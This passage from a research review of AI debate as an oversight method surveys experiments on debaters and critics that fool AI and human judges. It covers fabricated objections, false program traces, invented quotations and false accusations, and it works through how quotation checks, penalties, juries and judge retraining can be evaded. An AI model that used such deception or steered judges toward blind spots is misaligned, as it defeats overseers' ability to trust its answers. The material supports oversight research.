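| gpt-oss-120B, programs | 3.0% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, programs | 3.5% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, programs | 10.7% | 33% |

The puzzle figures rest on one or two cases each. For programs, an objection was a useful sign that the solution was wrong. Qwen3.5-122B objected to 73% of wrong programs and under 5% of correct ones, so its objections had a diagnostic value (the ratio of the two rates) of about 15. For Qwen3.5-35B the value was about 4. Training can reduce this value to 1, as it did for the critic that learned to condemn every mathematics solution.

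Elasky and colleagues think fabricated objections were rarer on the puzzles because a made-up rule has to fit several worked examples. A false account of what a program does can look plausible to a judge that isn't running the program. In one debate, the critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a step that lowered a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the faulty trace. A judge able to run the program could have settled the dispute at once.

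Telling a judge to check the program is a weaker remedy. The researchers originally told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and trace the program themselves. The Qwen3.5-35B judge sometimes responded by inventing bugs in correct programs that both debaters had approved. When the researchers removed the sceptical instructions, its score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 under consultancy but barely changed in debate. The same edit made gpt-oss-20B worse in every format, partly because more of its verdicts were garbled.

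Checking also needs a sound standard. Elasky and colleagues had an AI model review BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks, and it found faults in 57% of them, such as ambiguous instructions or broken tests. If a test was wrong, a critic could truthfully say that a good program would fail it. A debater in training would have an incentive to look for such faults, much as it would steer a legal dispute towards a badly drafted clause.

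### Quotations that a program can verify

A simple program can do some of the judge's checking. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used one in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where two AI debaters had read a science-fiction story and the judge had not. Whenever a debater quoted the story, the program searched it for those exact words and marked the quotation as verified or unverified. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

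After these debates, human judges answered 88% of questions correctly, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two possible answers. For an AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo, the figures were 76% and 48%.

The researchers then tested what the quotations contributed. Accuracy fell when debaters could argue but had no quotation tool, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. Accuracy was highest when debaters could only quote. Debaters limited to quotations can't accuse each other, so this result gives some support to rules that restrict what debaters may say about each other. But the test used an AI judge and short stories, where a few lines are often enough to answer the question.

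Verifying quotations stops a debater from inventing evidence or misquoting its opponent. The critic that invented quotations in the mathematics experiment would have failed this check every time. But Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions, so the protection still depends on the judge. Deleting unverified quotations before the judge reads the debate would be safer than labelling them.

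Exact matching does not detect omissions, so the honest debater still has to notice them. When human judges chose the wrong answer, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually with badly chosen quotations.

Pressure to persuade seemed to help debate in this setting. When Khan and colleagues generated 16 arguments at a time and kept the most persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. More persuasive debaters also used more verified quotations. But picking the best of 16 arguments is a much weaker search than training, and the judges had no other way to learn the truth. Khan and colleagues expect debate to work when debaters can present verified evidence, and warn that without it a dishonest debater could simply give a different account. They also note that some of a model's knowledge has no quotable source.

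### Evidence that a liar cannot cheaply supply

Research on lie detection offers a way to use checkable evidence even when the judge checks only some of it. Liars want to sound detailed but have reason to avoid details that an investigator could look up. The verifiability approach therefore counts only checkable details, such as a card payment, a phone call or a named witness.

In *The Verifiability Approach* (2014), Nahari, Vrij and Fisher told some participants that the reader would look for checkable details. Truth tellers then gave more of them, while liars did not, so the difference between the two groups grew. Coaching had the opposite effect in the experiments with Criteria-Based Content Analysis, where liars who knew the criteria scored almost as well as truth tellers. Liars who learn that true stories contain unexpected complications can make one up, but learning that the reader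 wants a witness's name does not provide them with a witness.

The difference comes down to cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that citing a piece of evidence raises a debater's chance of winning by 20 percentage points if nobody finds a fault in it, and that getting caught with false evidence lowers the chance by 50 points. If the judge catches false evidence with probability *r*, faking it pays when

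20(1 − *r*) > 50*r*,

which means when *r* is below about 29%. An honest debater with real evidence gains in either case. A developer can therefore announce this rule to both sides, as long as judges check often enough. Announcing that judges distrust jargon has no such advantage, because plain words cost the dishonest side as little as the honest side.

The approach mainly counters avoidance, because the judge looks for evidence the dishonest debater lacks instead of warning signs it can leave out. It can also help against false accusations if the judge demands the same kind of evidence from an accuser. In the detective-story debates, judges who relied on physical evidence were right more often overall, though most of that advantage came from one story.

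A debater could adapt by supplying checkable details that don't bear on the answer. It might quote ten genuine clauses about rent, repairs and parking. Human liars can do something similar by describing a real event from another day. The judge would have to count only the relevant details, which takes more understanding than counting them all. The evidence for counting checkable details also comes from people who feared exposure, whereas an AI debater avoids false evidence only if training has taught it that false evidence loses debates.

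### Making accusations specific

Rules about accusations address the second move but not avoidance. One possible rule would require an accuser to quote the offending words and say how the answer would change if the judge agreed. "My opponent is hiding behind jargon" fails this test, because the tenant still can't sublet if "underlet" is replaced with "sublet". "My opponent left out clause 31, which forbids this" passes if the accuser quotes the clause.

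This rule is only a proposal. Elasky and colleagues suggest a similar one for critics in training but have not tried it. They would reward objections that a judge can test, such as an input that breaks the program, and ask critics to say which premise would change the verdict.

A dishonest debater would probably respond by inventing a consequence. It could quote clause 31, say that the opponent took it out of context, and add that the ban may therefore not apply. The rule could also require the accuser to supply the missing context. Another option is cross-examination, which Barnes and colleagues explored in their work on debate. The honest debater could ask which other clause changes the meaning, and the charge would be weaker if the accuser named none.

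The rule would also make judges ignore some true complaints, because an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has no particular passage to quote.

Proving that one debater said something false doesn't show that the other debater's answer is right, especially if both have argued badly. A judge could strike out the false passage, decide the question on what remains, and punish the lie separately in the debater's score. This would keep the verdict closer to the evidence but weaken the idea in the original debate proposal that a single exposed flaw should lose the debate.

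### Penalties for false charges

A penalty sounds like an obvious deterrent, but losing the debate is not enough of one. Let *v* be a debater's chance of winning without an accusation, *f* the chance that the judge believes a false charge, and *s* the chance that the judge recognises it as false. Suppose that a charge the judge believes wins the debate and a charge the judge sees through loses it. Otherwise nothing changes. Accusing then pays when

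*f* + (1 − *f* − *s*)*v* > *v*, or *v* < *f* / (*f* + *s*).

If judges believe 30% of false accusations, so the accuser wins, and see through 40%, so the accuser loses, then making one helps any debater whose chance of winning is below 43%. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance raises it to 33%. The threat of losing hardly deters that debater, because it would probably have lost anyway.

The penalty therefore has to be worse than an ordinary defeat. If winning is worth 1 and the penalty subtracts *P* from the debater's score, the false charge in this example is not worth making when *P* is above about 0.58.

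The fine must also be low enough that honest debaters still make true charges. Suppose an honest debater has a 40% chance of winning, and that judges believe 60% of true charges and wrongly dismiss 20% as false. The debater then benefits from making a true charge as long as the fine is less than 1.4 times the value of a win. A fine equal to the value of one win would therefore deter the false charge without deterring the true one.

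If judges can't tell true charges from false ones, the result reverses, and the fine first silences the honest debater, who has more to lose. Suppose judges believe 30% of all charges and dismiss 40% as false. The honest debater should then stay silent once the fine passes 0.05, but the dishonest debater keeps accusing until the fine reaches 0.58. A fine is safe only after developers have measured how well judges tell true charges from false ones.

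Nobody appears to have trained debaters with such a penalty. The programming experiment came closest, with instructions that the critic would lose if it objected to a solution the judge accepted. That may be one reason fabricated objections were fairly rare. In training, though, the judge would decide whether an objection was false, so a critic that fooled the judge would still be rewarded. A commenter on the follow-up post complained that letting the critic agree makes this "just" a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format was not adversarial, and they hope to train debaters under both adversarial and non-adversarial rules.

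### The final statement

Experimenters already use simultaneous statements. In debates run by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, both sides wrote each round without seeing what the other was writing. Carro and colleagues chose this format because earlier work had found that judges may favour whoever speaks second.

A stricter but untested rule would also bar new accusations from the final statements, where nobody can answer them. Judges may forget to ignore what they have read, so a program or a second model would have to remove these accusations before the judge saw them.

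A debater could make a vague accusation early and make it specific only at the end. One mathematics critic did something similar when it first agreed with a solution and then attacked it in its last turn. The filter might therefore allow an accusation in a final statement only if it cites the same passage and alleges the same fault as an earlier one. The filter would sometimes remove legitimate replies too, such as an honest debater pointing out that its opponent had just misquoted the lease.

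### Several judges instead of one

A jury can help against either move if the jurors' errors are fairly unrelated, so that an argument that fools one judge doesn't fool most of the others. In the seminar talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) proposes juries as a partial remedy for debaters who steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots. But if jurors share a bias, voting can make the error worse.

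Suppose a panel of judges decides each question by majority vote. Each judge is right 90% of the time on ordinary questions and 30% of the time on questions that touch a shared blind spot (both numbers are invented). On any given question, the judges err independently.

| Questions | One judge | Three judges | Seven judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 90% | 97% | over 99% |
| Blind spot | 30% | 22% | 13% |
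| Half of each | 60% | 59% | 56% |

Adding jurors makes a jury nearly perfect on questions that individual judges usually get right, but less accurate on questions they usually get wrong. A debater who can steer every dispute toward the second kind of question is therefore more likely to win against seven judges than against one. Tests on ordinary questions would show only the improvement in accuracy.

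Jurors taught the same list of warning signs will miss the same tactics and may believe the same false accusations. Teaching each juror a different part of the list would make their errors less alike, but all of them could still miss an omission or a false claim made in plain words.

Carro and colleagues tested juries with people and with AI models. When they combined human judges' verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave confident judges more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of the methods they tried. Most of this improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. Individual judges in the pooled data were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so a plain vote added about one percentage point and a weighted vote about four.

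Weighting by confidence also gives a debater a new target. In these debates, judges who reported at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, so their confidence was some guide to their accuracy. In the detective-story debates, however, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. If a debater learned to make a few jurors very sure of a wrong answer, their votes could outweigh those of several doubtful jurors who were right.

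None of the jury methods made AI judges significantly more accurate than they were before the debate, and going from three judges to seven made no significant difference. The researchers had told some judges in these panels to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. Discussion made panels of identical models conform. In panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the minority gave way 54% of the time, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

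Judges in the minority gave up a correct view more often (26%) than they corrected a wrong one (18%). A false accusation that convinced two of three judges could therefore spread to the third. Discussion improved seven-judge panels that mixed five different models, from 58% to 64%. But those judges also had different invented personalities, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped. The debaters argued assigned positions and did not train against the panels.

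Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how closely AI jurors' errors go together. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 model scored 0.94 to 0.97 on a test with deliberately misleading answers. Models from another family, MiniMax, scored 0.66 to 0.71. By a standard formula, *K* votes with correlation *ρ* carry about as much information as

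*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. Seven votes with a correlation of 0.95 are therefore worth about 1.04 independent votes, and seven with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3. For the smallest Qwen3 judge, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent either.

Voting helps with random errors. Khan and colleagues took three verdicts from the same GPT-4-Turbo judge on each debate and reduced its errors by about a fifth, but further votes added nothing. A trained debater looks for the errors that remain after voting, which more votes do not address. Irving's rule for overwriting some of the judge's answers is aimed at those errors.

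### Retraining the judge on new tactics

The most direct reply to an adaptive debater is an adaptive judge. The loop would run as follows:

1. Train debaters against the current judge.
2. Run debates on questions with known answers and collect the ones the judge gets wrong.
3. Work out which tactics won, and teach the judge to resist them.
4. Train the debaters again against the improved judge.

Retraining judges on whatever the debaters actually did could counter both omission and false accusation. If debaters have learned to omit clauses while using plain language, or to accuse honest opponents of using jargon, the next course covers that tactic. This repeated retraining resembles adversarial training with strong attacks.

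Repeatedly retraining human judges is slow and expensive. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements, which took more than a thousand hours, or roughly ten minutes per judgement. If each round needed that many, ten rounds would take more than 10,000 hours, not counting the time to write new lessons. Developers would also have to update the model that predicts human verdicts, or the debaters would keep training against the old judge.

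AI judges are cheaper to retrain, and they need retraining as the models they judge improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three models to pick the correct one of two answers to difficult mathematics problems, using answers written by older, weaker models. All three judges were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models, under every training method tested.

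Retraining on the newer answers helped in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points. Teaching judges to imitate good verdicts helped only a little, while training them on pairs of good and bad verdicts helped most. The newer models' answers were not meant to fool these judges, so a judge would probably go out of date faster against debaters trained against it.

Judges also did worse on problems they had not seen in training, even when the same models wrote the answers. This seriously limits the loop, because step 2 can use only questions with known answers. A tactic that works only on questions without known answers would never appear among the judge's recorded mistakes.

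Another danger is that the judge learns only the latest opponent's habits. Suppose a dishonest debater can either bury clause 31 in jargon or summarise it falsely in plain words. Once the judge is trained to spot the jargon, the debater switches to false summaries. If the judge then learns to spot those but gets worse at spotting jargon, the debater switches back. Tests against only the latest debater would show improvement after each round of training, even though the judge had made no lasting progress.

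Singh and colleagues found that judges trained only on newer answers lost little accuracy on older ones, and some improved. In two of three judge models, training on older answers first and newer ones afterwards worked about as well on the newer answers as training on those alone. It also improved accuracy on older answers in two of the three. These results may not carry over to a debater that switches back and forth between tactics, because it picks tactics the judge has forgotten, whereas the newer answers in the study came from models that were generally better at mathematics.

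Developers can guard against this by keeping old examples in the judges' training and saving the debaters from every round. Each new judge would then face all the saved debaters as well as the latest one. Developers would also need to train some new debaters from scratch against the final judge, in case the saved ones had all missed a tactic.
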